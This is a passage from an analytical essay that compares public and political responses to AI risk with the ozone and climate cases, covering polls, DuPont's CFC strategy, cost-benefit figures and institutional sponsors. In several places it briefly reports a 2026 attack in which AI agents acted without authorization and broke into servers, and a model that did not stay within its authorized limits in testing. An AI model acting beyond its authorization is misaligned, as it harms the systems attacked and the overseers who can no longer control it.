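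Americans were already pessimistic about AI before July. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys with random samples. In the Pew Research Center's survey, which finished on June 28, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021 the ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one. Most of that change therefore happened without a dramatic event, or at least without this one. The change also left less room for a shock to shift opinion, since by 2026 a majority already held an unfavorable view of AI, whereas in 1988 many Americans were hearing of the greenhouse effect for the first time.

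A scare might still show up as a demand for action. In a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes a survey of six Western countries from September 13 to 15, in which 45 to 51 per cent of respondents in each country wanted a pause in developing more powerful systems. These are large numbers, but none comes with an earlier measurement for comparison.

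Legislators responded more slowly than pollsters. Politicians as far apart as left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon called for federal action. But The Straits Times noted in September that little had followed, and that the House of Representatives would be in recess until November.

### What people took the attack to mean

An event helps a claim only if people connect the two. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October in which 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, more than for any other danger reported. Job loss came next at 65 per cent, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

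That order is consistent with respondents having heard about a hacking incident and rated the most similar risk highest, but it can't prove that the attack was responsible, because no earlier round included the same question. A third of adults chose "high risk" for extinction, which is remarkable for the worst outcome on the list but much lower than Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. Roser infers from the Quinnipiac result that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, but the October figure suggests that many of them see this as possible rather than as a serious prospect.

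Quinnipiac also asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. In the July attack, agents acted without authorization, yet two months later most of the public still feared human misuse more. That is strong evidence against the idea that the attack has become a shared symbol of lost control. People may also be right to worry about misuse, which requires fewer assumptions.

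The attack also offered nothing to photograph, because it consisted of programs exchanging messages and breaking into servers. Ozone is invisible too, and NASA solved that problem by drawing a map of its ozone measurements. Nobody has yet drawn an equivalent for AI systems that exceed their instructions.

Party loyalty could limit the effect of further events. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in the October poll 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Pew's June figures were much closer together, at 56 and 49 per cent, but Pew asked about concern and excitement in general, so the polls do not show that the parties moved apart over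 the summer. Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

### Whose problem is it?

A hot crisis needs personal relevance, and this is where AI risk differs most from ozone depletion. Few people in the 1980s would have said that ultraviolet radiation was good for them personally. In the October poll, 50 per cent of Americans said this of AI, although 57 per cent said it was bad for society.

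Jobs are the most obvious personal risk. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The Bangladeshi magazine Kishor Alo (2026) describes another survey, in which two fears about AI entered the top ten American fears of 2026, though they concerned damage to politics and to the economy. The researchers first asked about AI that year, so the list does not show a trend.

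These fears make AI relevant to everyday life, but they don't make catastrophe relevant in the same way. Skin cancer helped the campaign against CFCs because ozone loss caused both the personal harm and the global one, by exposing people, crops and plankton to more ultraviolet light, so anyone who wanted to avoid melanoma had a reason to support a treaty. But someone who loses a job to a chatbot may want retraining, compensation or a tax on automation, and could get all of them without any reduction in the risk of losing control of AI.

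People can act on the warnings, at least in a small way. The polling firm Opinium found that almost one in four British adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it might threaten humanity. This resembles consumers giving up spray cans, and it is the best sign that the warnings had affected everyday life. But most had only reduced their use, and they were reporting their own behavior. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of Britons still used AI every week. Consumers who gave up spray cans also reduced the emissions that caused the damage, while using a chatbot less has no direct effect on how safely a company tests its next system.

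The incidents of 2026 have so far had an effect more like that of the summer of 1988 than that of the ozone hole. They gave claims-makers a dramatic event and a large audience, but the measured change in opinion is small, and many people seem to have seen them as a hacking problem. Advocates are in a better position than in 1988 in one respect, because AI agents undoubtedly carried out the attack, whereas Hansen's allies found that something other than global warming had largely caused the drought. It is still unclear whether concern will fade as it did after the drought, because most of the polls come from the first three months.

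AI risk **partly meets** the dramatization condition. Images of rebellious machines are widespread, but the best-known ones misrepresent how specialists think the danger would arise, and polls give no sign that the public has adopted the July attack on Hugging Face as a better image. Ozone depletion met the condition twice, first with a household object and later with a map. Both times people could see what was causing the harm and which product to stop making, but they could not see this from the Hugging Face attack.

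## Economic incentives: who gains and who pays

Hannigan's fifth condition is that someone must visibly gain from action, and he warns that the people who bear the cost will resist. Companies that made CFCs lost a large part of their market when Americans gave up CFC spray cans in the 1970s, but the company with the most to lose eventually asked governments to limit CFCs.

### DuPont's conditional promise

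By the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy. In June 1975 DuPont advertised a promise to stop production if "reputable evidence" of harm appeared. The promise set no standard of proof and named no outside judge, so the company would decide for itself whether the evidence was good enough. About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone-depletion theory "a load of rubbish", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company's tactics.

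Irving Shapiro, DuPont's chairman at the time, thought the chemical industry's habit of publicly resisting environmental rules was counterproductive, and in 1976 he had a senior colleague help Congress draft a law on toxic substances. But DuPont still resisted rules on its own products. It told officials that they could safely wait two or three years for research the industry was funding, and warned that businesses connected with CFCs added more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed over 200,000 Americans.

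In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large brands followed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. The federal ban that followed therefore met little public resistance, although it created no large group of winners. Alternatives such as pumps were cheap enough that few people outside the industry wanted to defend the old product. Hannigan's condition looks too demanding here, since a low cost was enough to make the ban acceptable.

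In 1979 DuPont stated, truthfully at the time, that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected". The Chemical Manufacturers Association, in *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), told a United Nations committee that measurements indicated a slight increase in ozone during the 1970s, though its method could detect only trends of at least 1 to 2 per cent a decade. The industry was citing real data, but some CFCs last for a century or more, so waiting until damage was measured would commit the world to decades more of it.

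### The change of position in 1986

In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions under a United Nations protocol. It said this was because CFC use was growing again and nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels and noted that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years.

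Maxwell and Briscoe also found commercial reasons. Two DuPont scientists had reviewed the evidence that summer and concluded that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss. Company officials also expected strict American rules and preferred a treaty that would bind their European rivals. The spray-can ban had already cost American manufacturers an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, while European companies went on selling CFCs for aerosols.

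The CFC business had also become unattractive. Excess capacity had kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. The replacements would cost five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill and capital to make them. Most customers could absorb the increase. If the coolant accounts for 1 per cent of the price of a refrigerator, a tenfold increase in its cost adds only 9 per cent to the price.

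In March 1988, nine days after the NASA panel reported, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. It now said the treaty's 50 per cent cut was too weak (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Los Angeles Times, 1988). Its letter to senators gave no date for ending production (*Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, Los Angeles Times), but Joseph Glas, who ran the company's CFC division, set the turn of the century as the target in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

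DuPont presented its 1988 decision as fulfilling its 1975 promise. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that management had effectively decided in 1986. We can't tell from the events of 1988 whether the evidence or the company's interests drove the decision, because by then both favored the same choice. In 1986, however, DuPont supported limits while maintaining that the evidence showed no immediate danger, which suggests that the threat of regulation and the prospect of a better business mattered at least as much as proof.

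DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement solvent, and Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Expected profits can evidently motivate a company's decision even if the actual profits later disappoint.

### Did the rules or the substitutes come first?

Pielke argues that in the ozone case, restricting CFCs and developing substitutes each made the other easier. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared the problem to the chicken and the egg because regulation created the market for substitutes and the promise of substitutes made regulation acceptable. Other explanations of the ozone treaty hold that governments restricted CFCs and industry then invented substitutes, or that substitutes already existed, so governments could act at little cost.

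Pielke points out that DuPont identified the chemical HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. He finds it unsurprising that the company came to support regulation. But the patent cannot be the whole explanation. In 1980 DuPont also helped found a trade association to fight new restrictions, and for six years it opposed rules that would have created a market for its patented substitute.

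The events in between support the view that regulation came first. When the Reagan administration lost interest in CFC rules, DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. Customers would not pay more for a substitute while the original was on sale. DuPont said in its 1986 statement that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentive to produce substitutes, and that with such an incentive, substitutes could be available in volume in about five years. Maxwell and Briscoe think this estimate greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out, because officials no longer had to imagine doing without refrigerators.

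The dispute is easier to settle if we separate knowing about a chemical from selling it. Chemists had identified promising compounds before the treaty, which made a treaty easier to accept. Companies built factories for them only when they expected the treaty to remove the cheaper competition. Pielke's account, in which the treaty and the substitutes each helped the other, fits this history better than either one-way explanation.

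A related claim is that DuPont changed sides because its patents were expiring. The sociologist Riley Dunlap said something similar in The New Republic's *What The Ozone Scare Can--and Can't--teach Us*, that the company had researched alternatives to prepare for the expiration. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision. They had a motive to say so, but the dates support them. CFCs date from the 1920s and American patents then lasted 17 years, so patents on the original compounds had expired long before 1986.

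Hannigan's list includes economic incentives, but policy can create those incentives. An analyst who looked for companies profiting from CFC limits in 1983 would have found hardly any, and might have concluded that a treaty was impossible.

### What two treaties would have cost the United States

Sunstein uses the protocols' expected costs and benefits to explain why the United States led the effort to adopt the Montreal Protocol but refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. His Montreal figures, in 1985 dollars, come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He compiled the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

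| Billions of dollars, United States only | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Same CFC cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Same emission cuts by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these estimates, each dollar spent under the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans about 170 dollars in benefits, and each dollar spent under Kyoto would bring them about 4 cents. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had joined. Participation by other countries added 2,202 billion dollars in benefits at no further cost.

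Economists often describe international agreements as solutions to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by letting the others pay, although all would be better off if all paid than if none did. Sunstein argues that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because paying was worthwhile even if no other country did. Climate change may well be one, but on these numbers the Kyoto Protocol did not solve it, because the United States would have lost even if every party had complied.

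Most of the Montreal benefits came from avoided skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. It assigned a money value to those lives and discounted the later ones. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years, with a yearly discount rate *r*, has a present value of

*B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

A million dollars a century from now is worth about 138,000 dollars today at a discount rate of 2 per cent, but only about 7,600 at 5 per cent. The EPA used a relatively low rate, which raised its total, but the treaty would have paid for itself even if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold.

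The Kyoto estimates are more fragile. Nordhaus and Boyer put the American cost anywhere from 91 billion dollars, if companies could trade emission permits worldwide, to 852 billion with no effective trading. Even the lowest figure exceeds the estimated benefit of 12 billion, but that benefit was small largely because the treaty would have done little. It set no limits for developing countries and would have reduced warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide damage from climate change at about 4 trillion dollars, and others put it much higher. The Kyoto estimates therefore help explain why the United States rejected this treaty, but they don't show that a stronger agreement would also have been a bad bargain.

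Sunstein argues that senators had a rough sense of the quantities in such tables, though he does not claim they consulted them. He also argues that the president's economic advisers settled a dispute within the Reagan administration by finding that the benefits of CFC controls far outweighed the costs. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objected that the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

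National totals also don't show who receives the money. Most of the people whom the EPA expected to save from skin cancer had not yet been born, so they could not lobby. In Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation, fewer than half a dozen large producers stood to share the profits from substitutes, while the costs were spread thinly over everyone who bought a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe expected climate policy to have the reverse pattern, with costs concentrated on particular industries and benefits dispersed across the world.

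### How the expected losers fought back

Ungar attributed the fading of global warming as a social problem in the early 1990s to the lack of a hot crisis. In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, McCright and Dunlap (2000) argue that he and others had overlooked the organized opposition. They collected 224 documents on global warming, dated 1990 to 1997, from the websites of 14 conservative American think tanks. They sorted the arguments into three counter-claims, and a document could make more than one.

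The most common counter-claim, in 71 per cent of the documents, was that the evidence for global warming was weak or wrong. The second, in 13 per cent, was that warming would bring benefits such as better harvests or lower heating bills. The third, in 62 per cent, was that policies against warming would do more harm than good, and nearly all of these documents predicted damage to the American economy.

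The think tanks produced 27 of the documents between 1990 and 1995, 31 in 1996 and 166 in 1997, the year of the Kyoto conference. The early documents were mostly books and long policy studies, but press releases and opinion articles became much more common as the conference approached. McCright and Dunlap conclude that the movement mobilized as binding limits became more likely. That is plausible, but they gathered the documents online in 1998, and the think tanks may not have put all their older work on the web. The study describes the movement's arguments and doesn't measure how many people they persuaded.

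Money was only part of the motive for opposing climate policy. A coal-industry group financed a magazine that supplied some of the documents, but the think tanks also objected to the policy because it threatened free markets, national sovereignty and limited government. A conservative with no shares in an oil company could still oppose the Kyoto Protocol. Compensating those who stood to lose money would therefore not have ended the resistance.

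The economics of climate policy have changed since then. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Manufacturers of solar panels and batteries now gain visibly from climate policy, as DuPont expected to gain from CFC limits. But climate change had been on the public agenda for decades before this manufacturing became a large industry.

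### The ledger for AI

Far more money is at stake in AI than was at stake in CFCs. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion. Axios relied on unnamed sources and Reuters on a single source, so both figures are uncertain. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than the year before. Much of that goes to data centers for AI. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, had doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion, including $89 billion from data centers.

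These companies don't all have the same interests, and some others would profit from rules.

| Group | Possible gain from binding rules | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Fewer new competitors, and customers who trust the product | Delayed or canceled models |
| Owners of data centers | Steadier demand if rules prevent a disaster | Buildings that earn less than planned |
| Chip makers | New products for monitoring how customers use chips | Fewer sales |
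| Auditors | Fees for inspections that the law demands | Blame for a failure they missed |
| Insurers | Premiums, if developers must carry liability cover | Claims too large to pay |
| Security firms | Contracts to isolate and monitor AI systems | Less work if companies build fewer systems |

Licensing or auditing rules could protect leading developers from smaller rivals, because compliance is often a fixed cost. A rule that cost every developer 50 million dollars a year would take less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's reported revenue, but half the revenue of a rival earning 100 million. A cap on how capable systems may become would hurt the leading developers most, so their support for one kind of rule is weak evidence that they would support the other.

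Auditors, insurers and security firms would gain much less than the developers could lose. If the law required the four large investors to spend one dollar on these services for every hundred they invest, the three trades would share about 7 billion dollars a year. That is a large income for a new profession, but the developers it would have to oppose have much more at stake. The three trades would also want AI companies to keep growing, because they would depend on those companies for work. Insurers can price the risk of a stolen database, but after a society-wide catastrophe there might be nobody able to pay a claim.

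The public would gain the most from effective rules, as it did with CFCs, but nobody can calculate that gain the way the EPA did. The United States has about 340 million people. At 10 million dollars a life, a round number close to what American agencies use, their deaths would be a loss of 3,400 trillion dollars. A rule that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a thousand would be worth 3.4 trillion dollars, more than four times the planned investment of the four companies. A rule that reduced it by one in a hundred million would be worth 34 million dollars, less than a single data center costs. The EPA could estimate each step from a ton of CFCs to a case of skin cancer, but economists have no comparable way to estimate how much a particular AI rule would reduce the chance of extinction.

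### Developers' promises and pauses

Anthropic once made a promise like DuPont's. Its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

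Both promises left the company to judge whether the condition had been met. DuPont's depended on evidence of harm, whereas Anthropic's revised position also depends on what its rivals are doing. That makes it a weaker commitment, but not an irrational one, because restricting companies in one country can hand the market to foreign competitors without ending the hazard, as DuPont's experience with spray cans shows. DuPont, too, insisted in 1986 that only cooperation among countries would work. A promise that lapses when rivals catch up is useful mainly as an argument for rules that also bind those rivals.

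Developers paused some work later in 2026, after that summer's incidents. OpenAI announced in August that it had halted one type of training for its newest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

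The companies gave something up by taking these actions, and DuPont did nothing comparable in the decade after its advertisement. But a chemical company that closes a CFC plant loses sales at once, whereas an AI company that pauses training can keep selling the models it already has. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. The canceled October release is a better counterpart to DuPont's promise, because OpenAI gave up a product it had been ready to sell. Outsiders still had no power to demand the decision or prevent its reversal.

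In September 2026 OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to coordinate the pace of development. When DuPont called for international limits forty years earlier, it knew roughly what it would sell under them.

### Does talk of catastrophe serve the industry?

Some critics think AI developers have profited all along from the claim that AI poses an existential risk. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. He starts with American tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence against cigarettes by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives found a better method,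 which is to direct attention to a future danger instead of casting doubt on a present one.

Kayser-Bril's argument relies heavily on timing. In 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed partly at documented harms such as discrimination. That March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on training more powerful models, but Kayser-Bril says none of them observed it. Musk registered a new AI company the same month. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril says she was pushing to weaken much of the act a few months later.

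The argument does not require a conspiracy. Even executives who sincerely believed in the danger would gain more from talking about it than about biased hiring software, because a future danger costs a company nothing today and warning of it supports the image of a responsible guardian that El Louadi distrusted. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation, as one would expect if Kayser-Bril is right.

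AI companies may have amplified claims of catastrophic risk in 2023, but they did not invent them. I. J. Good and Bostrom published their arguments long before these companies had products to protect. Kayser-Bril says that American government documents from 2016 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. But that year's White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* described a scenario in which people lost control of superintelligent machines, although it advised that such concerns should have little effect on current policy.

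There is also little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms. The AI Act became law in 2024 with its provisions on discrimination intact, and Hoes and Gilardi found no reliable sign that reading about extinction made people care less about immediate harms. AI companies also disagree about whether to slow down. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. If warning of catastrophe were simply good for business, one would expect Meta to do it too.

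Kayser-Bril published his theory in April 2026, before the pauses and the canceled release. Those events fit it poorly, since a company that only wanted attention could have issued another warning instead. The theory better explains the voluntary agreements of 2023. The next test is whether developers support rules that would limit their own most capable systems, or only rules that are harder for their smaller competitors to meet.

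The warnings could be accurate even if they serve the companies. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and CFCs were destroying ozone. Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that environmentalists look for such alliances of "the green and the greedy". A company's interest is a reason to check its claims against outside evidence, not to assume they are false.

### What could replace the dangerous product?

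A CFC substitute had to cool a refrigerator as well as the CFC it replaced. Regulators also needed a way to tell the two apart, and a chemist could do this with an instrument. AI has no agreed equivalent, though researchers have proposed some candidates.

One alternative to general AI systems is to build narrow ones, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. These can be very valuable, but they don't do the same job. Customers increasingly pay for systems that can work on many tasks for hours without supervision, and this autonomy also worries specialists. Bengio has founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It might replace general systems in research, but a business that wants an agent to book flights or write and run software would not regard it as a substitute.

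A closer equivalent would be an equally capable system that reliably stayed within its instructions. Businesses would have good reason to want one, since an agent that attacks other companies is a liability to its owner. Developers could charge more for it, and those with the best safety research would have an advantage, much as DuPont expected to have in chemistry. But inspectors would need a test that distinguished a safe system from one that only behaved well under observation. Without such a test, a developer could label any model safe, and customers would have no reason to pay more for a model that actually was safe.

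Some CFC substitutes still damaged ozone slightly, and one of them, HFC-134a, is a potent greenhouse gas. Governments accepted the substitutes as an improvement because scientists could measure how much less ozone each one destroyed. A partly safer AI system would be harder to accept on that basis, since nobody can yet say how much of the risk it would remove.

AI risk **partly meets** the economic incentives condition. Auditors, security firms and possibly the leading developers would gain from some rules, but the companies and investors who would lose from strict limits are much larger. The rating would rise if a developer could expect to earn more under binding rules than without them. DuPont came to expect this from CFC rules only after twelve years of pressure, and it already knew which substitute chemicals it could sell.

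## Institutional sponsors and the step to binding rules

Negotiations were already under way when DuPont called for a worldwide limit on CFCs in September 1986. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had been convening government experts on an ozone treaty since 1982. Hannigan's sixth condition is the support of an institutional sponsor such as UNEP. A sponsor gives a claim legitimacy, so that officials can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of a pressure group, and continuity, so that someone is still working on it after reporters have moved on.

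Both matter more for passing laws than for getting noticed. Hannigan describes lawmaking as a log jam of interest groups, each able to delay or defeat a proposal. He also borrows Kingdon's idea of a political window, which an event such as the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident can open. Campaigners can't choose when a window opens, but a permanent body can have a workable proposal ready.

Gould and colleagues saw the widest gap between reaching the agenda and winning a policy where the policy would take resources from large businesses, as strict limits on AI would. Popularizers and reporters have put AI risk on the agenda, so the prospects for such limits now depend more on whether anyone can do the slower work of getting them adopted.

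### What two UN agencies did for ozone and climate

In 1977 UNEP brought government experts to Washington, where they adopted a plan of action on the ozone layer. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency through which national weather services cooperate, took charge of much of the measurement. UNEP set up a committee to review the science regularly, and its executive director, the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba, pressed governments to negotiate.

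The result was the Vienna Convention of March 1985. It committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs, so it looked modest. Two months later, Farman and his colleagues published the Antarctic measurements. Governments now had a treaty they could add binding limits to, and delegates who already knew the subject and one another. They signed the Montreal Protocol thirty months after the convention.

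UNEP did much of this work when, by Pielke's count, newspapers were running few stories on ozone. This is the best evidence for the continuity that Hannigan's condition requires. Legitimacy came partly from a joint assessment that WMO, UNEP, NASA and other agencies organized in the mid-1980s. About 150 scientists contributed, which made it harder for a delegation to treat the science as an American opinion.

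WMO and UNEP also sponsored climate change as an issue. In October 1985 they and an international council of scientific unions held a conference in Villach, Austria. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* (Hughes 2024) describes the conference as pivotal in bringing climate change onto the political agenda. The participants stated that government policies on energy and fossil fuels could "profoundly" affect the rate and degree of warming, which made a scientific forecast something governments could make decisions about. WMO and UNEP established the IPCC three years later.

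Many accounts of the IPCC's origins rely on the idea of an "epistemic community", an international network of experts who identify a problem and inform the political response. Hughes notes that research on other environmental issues challenges the central role this idea gives scientists in treaty-making. The IPCC's history gives some reason for the same caution. Its former vice-chair Jean-Pascal van Ypersele says that an agreement between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher made it easier to create the panel. Scientists supplied the content, but governments decided to create a permanent body and kept their seats on it.

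Ozone and climate had the same sponsors but ended up with very different rules, so sponsorship can't explain the difference. This is consistent with Hannigan, who claims that a sponsor is necessary but doesn't claim that one is sufficient.

### When a large state withdraws

The United States' decision to leave the climate bodies is a hard test of whether they can last. On January 7, 2026, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw from the UN climate convention of 1992 and 65 other international bodies, including the IPCC, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio called such institutions redundant, wasteful or a threat to American sovereignty, according to the Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026).

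The United States left the Paris Agreement on January 27, 2026, under a notice in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), but it remains a party to the climate convention until February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It had largely stopped taking part before either date. It sent no delegation to the annual climate summit in 2025, and ABC News' *What to know about COP31* (2026) reported that no official delegation would attend the next one, in Turkey in November 2026. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went instead, and one of them called for a return to the Paris Agreement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), though they had no power to bring it about.

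No country can formally resign from the IPCC, because every member of the UN or WMO is eligible to belong. A government that wants to leave stops contributing instead. In March 2025 the United States missed a plenary session for the first time since the panel's founding, and it missed another in October. NASA ended its contract to run the support unit for one of the three working groups. The US government nominated no authors for the next assessment and paid nothing in 2025.

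Carbon Brief calculated that the United States had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union. The American contributions totalled about 67 million dollars, or less than 2 million a year on average. These are small sums for governments, and others have replaced some of the lost support. An alliance of American universities formed to support researchers, philanthropists paid for some of their travel, and 55 authors from American institutions still joined the assessment. The billionaire Michael Bloomberg and other donors promised to cover the American share of the climate convention's core budget, which is typically around 22 per cent.

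Experts disagree about how much damage leaving the convention did. Johan Rockström, who directs a climate research institute in Potsdam, told the Associated Press that it was more fundamental and more damaging than earlier withdrawals. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that it made little practical difference because the administration had already disengaged. She thought leaving ten years earlier would have been a serious threat. The two views are compatible if Rockström is talking about emissions and Depledge about whether the institutions will survive.

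They have survived so far, but they are struggling. In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time running to agree when the IPCC should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They also did not agree on a budget, which left the panel in a "serious funding crisis". One group of countries wants all the reports finished before a UN review of climate action in 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want some of the reports to come later.

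American withdrawal can't be the main cause of the dispute over dates, because governments first failed to settle it in 2024. The American absence also didn't make the remaining countries easier to unite at the summit in Turkey. In *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, the Union of Concerned Scientists blames rich nations and oil states for the outcome, though the Union is an advocacy group with its own demands. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, had warned that agreement might become harder without the United States, which had often acted as a broker.

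The IPCC has nearly 200 member governments, so no single one can abolish it, but any of them can delay its work because it decides by consensus. By contrast, several sponsors of AI risk each depend on a single government, which can abolish them.

### Who sponsors AI risk

An institution that sponsors AI risk as a problem needs a mandate that covers catastrophe, enough money, a reasonable prospect of lasting, and independence from the companies whose products it assesses, and few candidates have all four.

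| Sponsor | Mandate | Budget | Permanence | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests advanced models and studies serious risks, including loss of control | About £66 million a year | Part of a government department, with no law of its own | Public money, but access depends on agreements with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Standards and testing, with a focus on national security | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | The Commerce Department can change its purpose | Public money, but testing is voluntary |
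| EU AI Office | Enforces duties on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk | Part of the European Commission's budget | Enforces a law that only new legislation can repeal | Can demand documents and access |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Annual assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Depends on UN support and contributions | General Assembly resolution, with three-year terms for members | Members serve in a personal capacity |
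| Philanthropic funders | Whatever the donor chooses | Hundreds of millions of dollars in total | Lasts as long as the donor's money and interest | Some donors have invested in developers |

The British institute is the strongest technically. The government founded it in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and its researchers can test models before release. It also supports the International AI Safety Report, and so helps keep the claim before other governments. But a minister could close or redirect it without a vote in Parliament. The government showed how easily its purpose can be changed in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security" and narrowed its work to serious risks with security implications. That change probably brought the institute closer to AI risk. A British government update of September 2026 listed no bill on advanced AI that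 might have given the institute a basis in law.

The American counterpart has less money and a less certain future. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still works with developers on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But its name no longer includes "safety" and the Commerce Department now stresses American competitiveness, so the center may no longer sponsor the same claim about AI risk even if it survives.

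The EU AI Office has the firmest mandate, because the AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. A new commissioner might enforce the law weakly but could not abolish it. Unlike UNEP, which did not have to promote CFCs, the office must also promote AI in Europe, so its staff may have to weigh safety against growth.

The UN panel most resembles the IPCC. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its 40 members will publish a yearly assessment that does not prescribe policy. The panel covers all non-military AI, so catastrophe shares space in the assessment with inequality, development and many other concerns. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members. The panel has begun without the American support that the IPCC had for almost forty years before losing it.

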